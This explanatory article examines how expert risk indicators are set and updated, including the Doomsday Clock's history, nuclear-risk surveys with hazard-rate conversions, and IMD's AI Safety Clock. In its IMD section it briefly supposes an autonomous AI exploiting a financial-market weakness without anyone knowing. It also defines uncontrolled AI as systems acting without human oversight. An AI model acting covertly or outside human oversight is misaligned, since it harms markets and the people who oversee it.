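# Expert risk indicators for nuclear war and AI catastrophe: how they are set and updated

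## What a catastrophic-risk indicator reports

A catastrophic-risk indicator is a published measure of how close the world is to a very large disaster, or of how probable that disaster is. Its publisher revises the measure over time but keeps its name. The best known is the Doomsday Clock, published since 1947 by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that veterans of the US atomic bomb project founded in 1945. More recently, a business school has built a similar clock for artificial intelligence, and researchers have asked nuclear specialists to estimate probabilities directly. An indicator's reading is its value on a given date.

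The danger seems much the same in three recent readings. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (27 January 2026) announced the closest setting in the Doomsday Clock's history. The *AI Safety Clock*, run by the Swiss business school IMD, has stood at 18 minutes to midnight since March 2026. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) found that the median estimate among 110 nuclear specialists was a 5% probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045.

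These can't be converted into one another arithmetically. Comparing readings requires knowing four things about each: its endpoint (the event whose nearness or probability it describes), its forecast period (the time span a stated probability covers), its scale, and its revision rule (which determines when the publisher reconsiders the value).

### Endpoints

The survey has the most exact endpoint. Williams and colleagues asked for the probability that, by 2045, one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years. A single bomb that killed a few hundred thousand people in one city would not count. They chose this high threshold because they saw relatively little discussion of preventing the worst cases, compared with preventing any nuclear use.

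Other researchers have set the threshold elsewhere. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also took part in the 2024 survey, ran a tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated the chance of a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people, of a nuclear catastrophe and of human extinction by nuclear war. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) asked about any nuclear use and the escalation that might follow. These are very different events. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) holds that nuclear war is plainly a global catastrophic risk but that calling it existential is careless. If he is right, a forecaster can give a high probability of nuclear use and a tiny one of extinction without contradiction.

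Midnight on the Doomsday Clock originally meant a nuclear exchange. In 2007 the Bulletin began to count climate change, and the 2026 statement also covers engineered organisms and AI. In UChicago News's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, the Bulletin's former director Rachel Bronson concedes that "before and after midnight" is much harder to define for climate change, but she defends the metaphor because the climate has tipping points. The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* cites the nuclear analyst Stephen Schwartz's view that the 2007 change made it impossible to compare later settings with earlier ones.

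That objection seems right about levels but too strong about direction. A board can sensibly judge that this January is worse than last January, using the same list of dangers both times. "The closest it has ever been" is a bolder claim because it compares a 2026 reading for several dangers with the two minutes of 1953, which reflected the hydrogen bomb.

IMD's clock concerns uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that excels at cognitive tasks in general, acts without human oversight and can operate in the physical world. Midnight is the critical point at which such a system could inflict significant harm, though IMD doesn't specify a death toll for "significant". Because IMD's midnight requires only that harm be possible, a world that reaches it might still be unharmed, whereas the Bulletin's midnight is the catastrophe itself.

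### Forecast periods and hazard rates

A probability without a forecast period means little, because almost any disaster becomes likely over a long enough time. In IMD's list of expert opinions on AI, the period is often missing. The list includes the entrepreneur Elon Musk's estimate of a 20–30% chance of an existential AI catastrophe and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 10% chance of a civilisational one, both without a period. Geoffrey Hinton, another AI researcher, gives a 10% chance of human extinction within 30 years if governments do not regulate strictly. Of these three estimates, only Hinton's can be converted into a yearly rate, and that rate would apply only without strict regulation.

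That yearly rate is the hazard rate, *h*: the probability that the endpoint occurs in a given year, if it has not occurred already. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*. If the rate stays the same, the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and whatever is left over is the probability that the endpoint occurs at some point in the period:

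P = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

If the hazard rate is 1% a year, the chance of getting through 75 years without the event is 0.99^75, or about 47%, so the probability of the event in that period is about 53%. Adding the yearly rates would give 75%, which is too high because it counts years after the event has happened.

The same formula can be rearranged to convert a cumulative probability into an annual one, as *h* = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/*n*). The specialists answered in spring 2024 about risk by 2045, and 5% over those 21 years is about 0.24% a year. A risk of 1% a year is therefore about four times as large as a risk of 5% by 2045, although it sounds smaller.

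Williams and colleagues made this conversion for several earlier surveys. The table shows their own result alongside three of these: a 1997 survey by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the 2005 Lugar Survey of specialists in non-proliferation and national security, and the 2022 tournament.

| Survey | Who answered | Endpoint | Median probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
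| Lugar Survey, 2005 | 79 specialists | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 12 domain experts | Nuclear weapons cut the human population by at least 10%, by 2030, 2050 or 2100 | 1%, 3.4%, 8% | 0.11%, 0.12%, 0.11% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 110 experts | More than 10 million deaths within five years, by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |

The tournament row's forecasts of 1%, 3.4% and 8% are almost identical when converted to yearly figures, so the twelve experts expected a roughly constant danger rather than a greater one later in the century. In the last column, the yearly figure falls about ninefold between 2005 and 2024, from 2.2% to 0.24%. This does not show that specialists became less worried, because different people answered different questions. The 2005 question was about a nuclear attack of any size, and the 2024 question was about 10 million deaths. Converting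 to yearly figures adjusts for the length of the forecast period but not for differences in the event being forecast.

The annual figure also assumes a constant rate, which is a simplification. A 5% chance by 2045 could mean that the danger is spread evenly over two decades or concentrated in one year in the 2030s. A fixed end date makes repeated surveys hard to compare. If someone repeats the survey in 2030 and the experts still believe the risk is 0.24% a year, their answer should fall to about 3.6%, because only 15 years will remain. The drop would look like good news even though the experts' estimate of the annual risk had not changed.

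### Ranks, scores and probabilities

The two clocks show only a ranking. A setting nearer to midnight means that the publisher judges the situation to be worse, but not how much worse. The Doomsday Clock has never had a unit. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the artist Martyl Langsdorf set the hands at seven minutes to midnight for the first cover because the position "suited my eye". The board moved the hands by 20 seconds in 2020 and by one second in 2025, but this does not mean that the news of 2020 was twenty times as bad. The board asked the public to take the single second as a sign of extreme danger.

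Comparing one clock with another makes even less sense. In 1991, after the collapse of the Soviet Union, the Bulletin set its Clock to 17 minutes to midnight, the safest reading in its history. IMD's reading is one minute farther from midnight, yet IMD presents it as a call for vigilance. Some organisations give AI companies letter grades, which likewise rank a B above a C without specifying how much better it is.

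A composite index looks more exact than it is. Its makers score several components, give each a weight and combine them into one number. The result depends on those weights, so changing them can change the score even when the risk itself hasn't changed. A score of 60 also need not mean twice the danger of 30.

A probability means the same thing outside the indicator that produced it, so 5% is five times 1% whoever gives the estimate. A government can multiply 5% by 10 million deaths to get an expected toll of at least 500,000, then compare that with the expected toll of a pandemic. Words convey probability less reliably. Williams and colleagues recall that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at the Bay of Pigs at 30%, then described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. They also cite a 2018 survey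 in which people read "a real possibility" as anything from 20% to 80%.

These numbers can suggest more certainty than anyone has, as critics often say, but they also make disagreement visible. The middle half of the specialists' answers ran from 1% to 18.5%. The median of 41 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on questions that have since resolved, was 1%, and a sample of the American public gave 10%. Scouras describes estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war as mostly intuition, ranging from zero to certainty. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment used the disagreement between forecasters and specialists as a rough measure of how uncertain the whole exercise is. A clock shows only one time, so readers cannot see any disagreement on the board that set it.

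### Why nobody can score these readings

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain makes hundreds of such forecasts a year, so anyone can check whether it rained on about 30% of those days. Neither a nuclear war with 10 million dead nor an AI catastrophe has ever happened, so forecasts of them can't be checked this way.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens gives only limited evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 1% and another puts it at 5%. If none happens, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 99 to 95, which should hardly change anyone's mind. A catastrophe would favour the second by five to one, but it would still be a single case.

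The obvious substitute is a forecaster's record on other questions. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence that some people forecast better than chance comes from questions one to six months ahead. Whether this skill carries over to decades is disputed. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) contrasts moderate optimists with radical sceptics, who think small disturbances compound until long-range prediction becomes impossible. The 2024 survey therefore included some questions that resolve in 2026 or 2030, and it also asked participants to guess the median expert's answers. The second test can identify people who understand expert opinion well, but it cannot show whether that opinion is right.

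Symbolic indicators, those with no stated conversion into probability, avoid the problem by not making a forecast. In answers to common questions that Transcend reposted, the Bulletin says that the Clock is "not a forecasting tool" and that the board studies past events and existing trends. IMD likewise does not claim to predict uncontrolled AI. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a track record, but if no outcome could contradict a reading, accuracy can't be a reason to trust it. The Bulletin is also less modest in its 2026 statement, which cites the previous year's warning that any delay in changing course "increased the probability of catastrophe".

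### Danger over decades and danger this week

People who ask how close the world is to nuclear war may mean either the long-run danger or the chance of war in the next few days. The long-run danger comes from arsenals, alliances, doctrines and technology and changes over years, while the chance of war in the next few days can jump overnight. The Bulletin made this distinction as early as 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, when it wrote "We do not advise Americans that doomsday is near" but added that they had reason for deep alarm. Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock* points out that the hands did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, because the Clock does not follow day-to-day threats.

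A hypothetical crisis shows how much short-term and long-run risk can differ. At 0.24% a year, the chance of catastrophe in an ordinary week is about 1 in 21,000. If a confrontation multiplies that chance by a hundred for two weeks, it rises to about 1 in 210 in each of those weeks, enough to justify leaving a capital city. Yet the probability of catastrophe by 2045 rises only from 5% to about 5.9%, and it returns to roughly its earlier level once the crisis passes. A survey taken a month later might show no change, and that could be the correct result for a measure of long-run danger.

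Long-run readings should take crises into account, because a near miss may reveal that safeguards were weaker than people had thought, and a war may alter relations between two countries for a generation. The median expert in the 2024 survey would roughly triple their forecast for 2045 if they learned that fighting between Russia and the United States would kill 500 people before 2030.

The right speed for a reading to change therefore depends on the danger it is meant to measure, but the revision rule limits how fast it can change. Under calendar revision, the publisher reconsiders the reading on fixed dates, as the Bulletin does each January. Under event-driven revision, the publisher reconsiders it when a stated kind of event occurs. Under continuous revision, the reading changes whenever a forecaster updates a forecast or a data feed changes.

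IMD promises updates "regularly or as developments necessitate", but doesn't specify which developments would qualify. The 5% estimate has no revision rule. It records what 110 people thought in the spring of 2024 and won't change unless someone asks them again.

An indicator's lag is the time between an event and the first reading that reflects it. India and Pakistan exchanged drone and missile attacks in May 2025, and the first Clock setting to reflect them came about eight months later, in January 2026. That delay is tolerable for judging the long-run danger in South Asia, but it meant that nobody could use the Clock in May to judge whether the fighting would turn nuclear.

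## How the Doomsday Clock is set

The Bulletin's calendar explains the eight-month wait after the fighting of May 2025. The Science and Security Board, which sets the Clock, meets twice a year. CNN (2018) reported that the meetings are in June and November and that any move of the hands follows in January. The Bulletin announces a setting every January even when the hands don't move, and the next announcement should come in January 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026).

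### Who decides, and how

The Board had 18 members in April 2024, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board*. Judging by their biographies, five worked mainly on nuclear weapons and arms control, five on climate and energy, three on biosecurity or public health, and two on cyber policy or military technology. The other three were Daniel Holz, the University of Chicago astrophysicist who chairs the Board; Jerry Brown, a former governor of California; and Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president. No member was a specialist in AI. Members also advise the magazine's editors, speak for the Bulletin in public, and look for new experts to join the Board.

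Board members study particular threats in depth and talk to many people outside the Board, Holz told Liron Shapira, who hosts an interview programme about extinction risks, in early 2026. They then ask whether things got better or worse over the past year across all the ways civilisation could end, and talk until they agree on a time. In a 2021 interview that appears in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026), Bronson called this "very, very uncomfortable" for the experts, because they have to set aside all nuance and answer better, worse or the same, even though a leading climate scientist, for example, may know very little about the others' fields.

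The Board also consults the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, a group of eminent supporters. The sponsors included 16 Nobel laureates in 2015 and 15 in 2018. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2020 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2020) put the number at 13, and by 2026 it had fallen to eight. The sponsors only advise, and the Bulletin doesn't publish their advice.

The Board does not have to wait until January to move the hands. Bronson said in an interview for The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the Bulletin reserves the right to move them at any point. It chose not to when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

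Each January, the Bulletin publishes a time and a statement of its reasons. It does not publish weights for the different threats, a vote count or a record of the other settings that members proposed, and it has no rule for converting evidence into seconds. Holz told Shapira that the setting comes from "informed discussion and consensus, but there's no math involved".

Holz would like more mathematics, and has started work on a "doomsday equation" that would list each danger, give it a starting probability and specify how the dangers affect one another. So far he has found that the interactions matter most. Each danger taken alone yields a reasonable-sounding number, but even mild links between them change the total radically. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war this century is 10% in a stable climate and 30% after severe disruption, and that severe disruption has a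 50% chance of happening. The overall chance of nuclear war is then 20%, double the stable-climate figure. This increase is separate from any deaths caused directly by heat or flooding.

Shapira suggested that the Board should estimate a probability first and publish a table for converting it into clock time. Holz liked the idea. His personal estimate of the chance that civilisation ends from any cause over roughly a century is a distribution that peaks somewhere between 30% and 50%, and he would be shocked if the true figure were below 20%. If the annual risk is constant, 30–50% over a century is about 0.36–0.69% a year. The Board has not adopted Holz's estimate as the meaning of the clock's 85-second setting.

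### From one editor to a yearly announcement

Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor and a leading campaigner for international control of atomic energy, moved the Clock's hands himself for its first 26 years, when it had no board. He first did so in 1949, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, when he consulted colleagues and changed the cover from seven minutes to midnight to three minutes. He knew many scientists and, by the Bulletin's account, was good at capturing what they generally thought. He explained each decision in the magazine.

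Rabinowitch wrote that the Clock was meant to show "basic changes in the level of continuous danger" in which people live in the nuclear age, and was "not a gauge to register the ups and downs of the international power struggle". He could therefore leave the hands at two minutes to midnight from 1953 to 1960, through several international crises, without thinking that the Clock had failed.

When Rabinowitch died in 1973, the Bulletin's board of directors took over setting the Clock. The Science and Security Board has existed in its present form since a 2008 vote split the board of directors into that body and a separate Governing Board, although Bronson and others date its responsibility for the Clock from 1973. Rabinowitch moved the hands seven times, including four moves away from midnight. The directors made 11 moves, three of them away from midnight. The present Board has made nine,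 and only the first, in 2010, was away from midnight.

Yearly announcements are also newer than the Clock itself. The Bulletin says the people in charge have met twice a year since 1973, but until 2012 its list of past settings includes only changes. From 2015 the list has an entry for every January, even when the Clock did not move, as in 2016, when it stayed at three minutes. Yearly announcements were therefore normal practice by 2015 at the latest. Because of them, readers in 2022 knew that the Board had reviewed the 100-second setting and kept it, which readers in 1977 could not know about the nine minutes set in 1974.

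The table lists the first setting and all 27 changes, with the main reasons the Bulletin gave. A minus sign marks a move towards midnight.

| Year | Time to midnight | Change | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 min | – | First cover |
| 1949 | 3 min | −4 min | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 min | −1 min | US and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1960 | 7 min | +5 min | Superpowers avoid direct confrontation |
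| 1963 | 12 min | +5 min | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1968 | 7 min | −5 min | Regional wars; French and Chinese bombs |
| 1969 | 10 min | +3 min | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 1972 | 12 min | +2 min | US–Soviet treaties on missiles and missile defence |
| 1974 | 9 min | −3 min | First Indian nuclear test |
| 1980 | 7 min | −2 min | Stalled disarmament |
| 1981 | 4 min | −3 min | Soviet war in Afghanistan; harder US policy |
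| 1984 | 3 min | −1 min | US–Soviet dialogue almost stops |
| 1988 | 6 min | +3 min | Treaty banning intermediate-range missiles |
| 1990 | 10 min | +4 min | Fall of the Berlin Wall |
| 1991 | 17 min | +7 min | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) |
| 1995 | 14 min | −3 min | Over 40,000 nuclear weapons remain |
| 1998 | 9 min | −5 min | Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests |
| 2002 | 7 min | −2 min | Fear of nuclear terrorism; US rejects treaties |
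| 2007 | 5 min | −2 min | North Korean nuclear test; climate change |
| 2010 | 6 min | +1 min | US–Russian arms talks; Copenhagen climate summit |
| 2012 | 5 min | −1 min | Inaction on weapons and climate |
| 2015 | 3 min | −2 min | Climate change; new nuclear weapons programmes |
| 2017 | 2 min 30 s | −30 s | Trump's remarks on nuclear weapons and climate |
| 2018 | 2 min | −30 s | Nuclear tensions; misuse of information technology |
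| 2020 | 100 s | −20 s | Leaders reject negotiations and institutions |
| 2023 | 90 s | −10 s | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 s | −1 s | Leaders fail to change course |
| 2026 | 85 s | −4 s | "Failure of leadership" |

Six of the eight moves away from midnight followed a treaty or, in 2010, talks that had nearly produced one. Bronson told The Walrus that arms control agreements and changes in military posture tend to move the hands back. The defence analyst Keith Payne objected in the National Review in 2010 that the Clock makes too much of formal arms control. His objection has some merit, since a board can hardly miss a signed treaty but may never discuss an unpublicised improvement in the reliability of warning systems.

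### Adding threats to a nuclear clock

When the Bulletin added climate change in 2007, it also added rapid developments in the life sciences and other new technologies. Before then, the Clock had mostly, but not only, reflected nuclear risk. In 1980 the Bulletin explained a two-minute move partly by "crises of resources" and growing irrationality in the conduct of states. After 2007 it considered non-nuclear concerns regularly. It cited reactor safety in 2012 and online disinformation in 2018. In 2020 the Board described information warfare as a threat multiplier, meaning that it weakens society's ability to deal with every other danger. By 2026 the list included the spread of autocracy.

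Adding threats to the list can move the Clock closer to midnight even if no single threat has grown, because the risk of any one of several catastrophes is at least as high as the risk of nuclear catastrophe alone. The Bulletin moved the Clock from seven minutes to five in the same year that it added climate change to the list and cited North Korea's first nuclear test. Nobody can tell how much of that move reflected greater danger and how much came from the broader definition.

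The Bulletin's leaders nevertheless compare settings across the decades. Bronson said of the two-minute setting in 2018 that "we thought things were as dangerous as they were in 1953". Holz called January 2026 the most dangerous moment in the Clock's history. Yet each year the Board asks itself what has changed since the year before. It took 25 changes to get from the 1953 setting to the 2026 one, of which Rabinowitch made five, the directors 11 and the present Board nine. Each new group started from the setting it inherited, so if any of them moved the hands too far, the current setting still includes that error.

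A fair comparison of 1953 and 2026 would look at the same threat in both years, and nuclear weapons are the obvious choice because they existed in both. Holz told Shapira that the world's stockpile has fallen from more than 70,000 weapons to about 13,000. When it peaked in the mid-1980s, the Clock stood at three minutes to midnight. But stockpile size alone doesn't determine the danger. Holz thinks 13,000 weapons could still end civilisation many times over, and New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. If the Board wants to defend "closest ever", it could publish a nuclear-only setting beside the combined one. For now, the claim that 2026 is more dangerous than 1953 is the judgement of well-informed people, and the Clock settings for the two years add no support to it.

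### Smaller and smaller steps

The hands moved in whole minutes until 2015. The first half-minute step came in 2017, and in 2020 the Board began to count in seconds. In 1991 the directors argued vigorously over how far back to move the minute hand. They chose 17 minutes to midnight, which put it outside the last quarter-hour that Langsdorf had drawn in the original design. That move was 420 seconds, compared with a total of 35 seconds for the four moves from 2020 to 2026.

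The steps toward midnight have shrunk partly because there is less time left to remove, but they have also shrunk as a share of the remaining time. The 1949 move removed 57% of the time left, and the 2015 move removed 40%. Each step from 2017 to 2020 removed between 17% and 20%. The share fell to 10% in 2023 and about 1% in 2025, then rose to 4.5% in 2026.

Counting in seconds lets the Board express more. AFP's *‘Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight, a year into Trump term* (2026) linked the one-second move in 2025 to guarded hopes that the new US president would pursue peace. A board limited to whole minutes could not have expressed "slightly worse, with some hope". A writer in UnHerd finds the use of ever-smaller units ridiculous. That's harsh, but a discussion among 18 people from different fields probably cannot distinguish 89 seconds from 88. The 2025 move shows that the Board thought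 the situation had worsened, but its exact size probably adds very little information.

At the average pace since 2018, the hands would reach midnight in about 2045, but the Board can always choose a smaller step. It has never said what, short of the catastrophe itself, would justify midnight. The Clock may lose public attention, because every January since 2020 the Bulletin has announced a setting that matched or broke the record for closeness to midnight. Ball (2023), in *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, compared the Clock to a 100-point risk scale that never drops below 99, and wrote, "If you're always on red alert, you're never actually on red alert." This comparison is unfair to the older Clock, which was meant to cover only the last quarter-hour and has used all of it, but it fits the settings since 2020 well, since they all lie within 15 seconds of one another.

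The Clock has plenty of room to move away from midnight, but the small recent steps make that room awkward to use. All eight changes since 2012 have been towards midnight. If Washington and Moscow came close to a new arms treaty and the Board moved the hands back one minute, as it did in 2010, the Clock would show 145 seconds to midnight. One promising negotiation would cancel all the movement since January 2018, including the Board's response to the war in Ukraine. Moving the hands back only four or five seconds would avoid that, but it would look like a poor reward for a treaty when Rabinowitch moved them back five minutes for the test ban.

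### From a list of dangers to 85 seconds

The Board opened its statement of 27 January 2026 by recalling the previous year's warning. It accused Russia, China, the United States and other major countries of becoming more aggressive instead of heeding that warning. It then discussed the dangers in each field in turn.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists acknowledged slight hope on nuclear weapons at the start of 2025, since Trump was trying to halt the war in Ukraine and had suggested that the major powers might denuclearise. But the Board cited three conflicts involving nuclear-armed states: the war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June. It also cited China's growing arsenal, new delivery systems in China, Russia and the United States, the planned US missile defence system Golden Dome, and the possibility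 that the United States would resume explosive nuclear tests. New START was also about to lapse.

The climate case relied more on measurements. Atmospheric carbon dioxide had reached 150% of its pre-industrial level, 2024 had been the warmest year in a 175-year record, and Europe had suffered more than 60,000 heat-related deaths for the third time in four years. None of the last three UN climate summits had emphasised phasing out fossil fuels.

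The Board's discussion of biology gave the most space to "mirror life", artificial cells made of molecules that are mirror images of those in natural organisms. Scientists from nine countries had warned in December 2024 that such cells might escape the normal controls on growth and spread through every ecosystem. The Board also cited AI-aided design of pathogens, state weapons programmes and the decline of US public health agencies. It then discussed AI briefly and ended with the rise of autocracy, which it considered an obstacle to dealing with all the other threats, though not an existential threat in itself.

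The Board set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight "because of this failure of leadership", so its stated reason for the move is how governments responded to the dangers rather than the sum of the dangers. This is an understandable reason to move the hands forward, since most of the listed dangers had got worse and the people able to reduce them were mostly making them worse still. But it doesn't justify a move of exactly four seconds, because the same list would support 88 seconds or 75 equally well.

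Some of the evidence would favour moving the hands forward in almost any year. Carbon dioxide, for example, reaches a new high nearly every year while emissions continue. If the Board counts each record as a deterioration, its yearly assessment is biased towards midnight. The air strikes on Iran are different, because a year without such an attack is possible and would count as an improvement.

The New START treaty shows how loosely the size of a Clock change is tied to events. In January 2010, when negotiators had almost finished the treaty, the Board cited their progress as a main reason for moving the hands back one minute. In January 2026, the treaty's approaching end was one of about a dozen reasons for moving them forward four seconds. The simplest explanation is that a second on the Clock doesn't represent a fixed amount of risk, though the treaty may have mattered less by 2026, or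 the Board may have already accounted for its loss in earlier years.

The Board also listed steps that might turn the hands back. It wanted the United States and Russia to resume talks on their arsenals, all nuclear powers to keep to the moratorium on test explosions, and governments to prevent the creation of mirror life. It asked Congress to support renewable energy, and the three largest military powers to agree on guidelines for AI in their armed forces, especially in nuclear command and control. It did not say how far back any of these steps would move the hands.

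### Objections and replies

Critics most often complain that the Clock has no formal method. Alex Barasch argued in Slate that the Bulletin neither explains how it reaches a setting nor tries to quantify it, and that keeping humanity on permanent high alert helps neither science nor policy. Ball asked where the formal methodology was and whether anyone had peer-reviewed it. The Clock's defenders largely accept that it lacks one. Armstrong (2015), in *Climate change has kept the Doomsday Clock ticking*, thought it was good that the symbol has "no real probabilities attached to it", because those probabilities are extremely hard to estimate. *The Doomsday Clock is still at 90 seconds to midnight*, a defence published in The Conversation, accepts that the criticisms are accurate but argues that they miss the point, because the Clock is a metaphor and, "for lack of a better term, a vibe".

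Calling the Clock a metaphor excuses the lack of a formula, but not the lack of a published record. Without calculating anything, the Board could publish how many members favoured each setting, or what the nuclear and climate specialists each concluded about their own field. The defence is also hard to reconcile with how the Bulletin's own people describe the setting. Holz presented the 2026 setting as the Board's assessment that civilisation has never been in greater danger, which is a claim that could be true or false.

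Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, objected in 2016 to the "grab bag of threats" behind the clock's reading, which he thought could paralyze people. Someone who hears that the threats of nuclear war, warming, pathogens and disinformation have together moved the clock four seconds closer to midnight doesn't know where to start. Smaller problems can be more encouraging. Engineers, for example, reduced the danger of nuclear war by making warheads less likely to detonate by accident.

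Holz made a point in conversation with Shapira that is a good reply to Sandberg, though he wasn't answering him. He asked whether AI or nuclear weapons would have ended civilisation if an AI system in a nuclear command chain malfunctioned and launched missiles. Climate change raises the same difficulty. Holz agreed that it is likely to kill far fewer people directly in the coming decades than a nuclear war would, but drought and migration could cause such a war. He therefore prefers to ask how much all the other dangers would fall in a world without climate change. This is a sound reason for having a combined reading, but it doesn't justify having only that. A minister deciding between missile talks and pathogen controls would get more from separate readings for each danger.

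The psychologist Steven Pinker considers the Clock a political stunt. He cites its founder's stated aim, "to preserve civilization by scaring men into rationality", and points out that the hands stood at seven minutes to midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, but at five in the far calmer 2007. Rabinowitch's account of the Clock's purpose partly answers this criticism. If the hands show continuous danger and ignore passing crises, they may well be closer to midnight in a quiet year than in a terrifying one. But the present Board no longer works as Rabinowitch did. He waited years for a basic change in the danger, while the Board reports every January and has moved the hands by one second and then by four, so it seems to be registering short-term ups and downs.

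Six of the Clock's eight moves away from midnight came under Republican presidents, and the Board moved the hands forward twice under Barack Obama, which suggests that it does not favour Democrats. But the Board does judge individual leaders. Bronson told The Walrus that the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement had raised hopes of moving the hands back in 2017, but that Trump's election and his withdrawal from both agreements led the Board to move them forward. When that setting was announced, however, Trump had been president for less than a week and had left neither agreement, so the Board was reacting to what he had said he would do.

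Alexandra Bell, who now leads the Bulletin, faced the same charge in January 2026. In *Ο κόσμος βρίσκεται πιο κοντά από ποτέ στην «Ημέρα της Κρίσεως»*, a Greek news report on the announcement by Reporter.gr, she acknowledges that the Trump administration's actions obviously affected the Clock but adds that the Clock is about global dangers. That seems a fair but incomplete answer. Once the Board treats leaders' conduct as a cause of danger, it has to make political judgements, and its phrase about Trump's "war on renewable energy" will persuade mainly those who already agree.

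### Does anyone act on it?

Bell said the Clock is meant to warn people, not to predict the future. Sandberg had made a similar distinction in *Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight* (The Conversation, 2015), writing that doomsday predictions are rarely informative but that good ones can be "directive" because they urge people to fix the world. If that is the aim, the Clock should be judged by what people do in response to it.

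The Clock draws more daily visitors to the Bulletin's website than anything else there. It appears throughout the graphic novel *Watchmen*, and later editions of Trivial Pursuit include a question about it. Bronson told Esquire Singapore that people use it in classrooms and at the highest levels of politics. None of this is evidence that a government has ever changed a policy because of a setting.

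Some critics think the Clock may do harm. Ball argues that hope mobilises people at least as well as fear, and that "90 seconds" suggests it is already too late. Vaughan (2018), in *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of*, objects that the Clock undermines the Bulletin's mission of putting events into context. Bronson has heard from people who complain that the Bulletin is scaring their children, and from others who thank it for acknowledging that things are not going well. But people who write letters tend to have strong feelings. A researcher could study the Clock's effect on everyone else by showing the new setting to some readers, giving others the same news without it, and comparing how much each group did about it in the following months.

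## How AI safety clocks, grades and capability thresholds are set

The Doomsday Clock treats AI as one danger among several. Other publishers deal with AI alone and measure different things. IMD intends its clock to show how near the world is to an AI system that nobody controls. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on their precautions. Several of the companies also rate the dangerous abilities of each new model they build. Because precautions and abilities are assessed separately, a company can earn a better grade in the same month that its newest model reaches a more dangerous level.

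### IMD's AI Safety Clock

When IMD (2024) launched its AI safety clock in September 2024, a team at its centre for digital and AI transformation set it at 29 minutes to midnight. The team judges how close uncontrolled artificial general intelligence is by looking at three abilities of AI systems: sophistication (skill at reasoning and solving problems), autonomy (working without human input) and execution (acting on the world through robots, weapons, power grids or social networks).

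IMD gives the example of a sophisticated system that finds a weakness in the financial markets. If the system is also autonomous, it can exploit the weakness without anyone knowing. Yet IMD thinks even a highly sophisticated and autonomous system would pose only a limited risk if it couldn't carry out its plans, which suggests multiplying the three abilities. If a system scored 0.9 for sophistication, 0.9 for autonomy and 0.1 for ability to carry out its plans, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the product would be 0.08 and the average 0.63. The clock could therefore be much further from midnight if the scores were multiplied than if they were averaged. IMD has published neither scores nor a rule for combining them.

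IMD's dashboard collects material from more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, along with expert reports, and its staff add their own research. They look at language models (the technology behind chatbots), chips, robots, weapons and infrastructure, as well as laws, official guidelines and the safety policies of the big developers. But IMD has published no formula for converting this material into minutes, so readers can't work out the clock's setting from the number of sources it draws on.

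IMD argues that combining the views of people with different expertise improves accuracy, especially when each of them works independently. That is a good principle, but IMD's account of its method doesn't name the assessors or give their separate judgements, so outsiders can't check whether they worked independently. The account is also out of date. It still gives the clock's reading as 29 minutes, and it describes California's SB 1047 as promising, although the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

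IMD (2025) explained the first four readings, and IMD (2026) explained the fifth. Many of the reasons concern AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

| Date | Time to midnight | Change | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 min | – | Rapid advances in language models; early agents |
| December 2024 | 26 min | −3 min | Breakthroughs in agents; AI companies' defence ties |
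| February 2025 | 24 min | −2 min | Cheap open-source models; US deregulation; companies' shift away from safety |
| September 2025 | 20 min | −4 min | GPT-5; large businesses adopt agents; military AI |
| March 2026 | 18 min | −2 min | Four major models in 25 days; agents in everyday software; military AI |

IMD called the September 2025 move the clock's biggest leap yet. It was the largest single move, but the clock's average pace had slowed. The clock moved five minutes in its first five months, or about one minute a month. The four-minute leap covered almost seven months, or about 0.6 minutes a month, and the pace fell again to 0.3 in the six months to March 2026. The clock slowed even though IMD reported that AI was speeding up and described the pace of new models in that last period as relentless. IMD may have wanted to leave room for later moves before midnight, or it may never have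 intended equal steps to mean equal changes in danger. Its page still showed 18 minutes on 5 September 2026, nearly six months after the last move.

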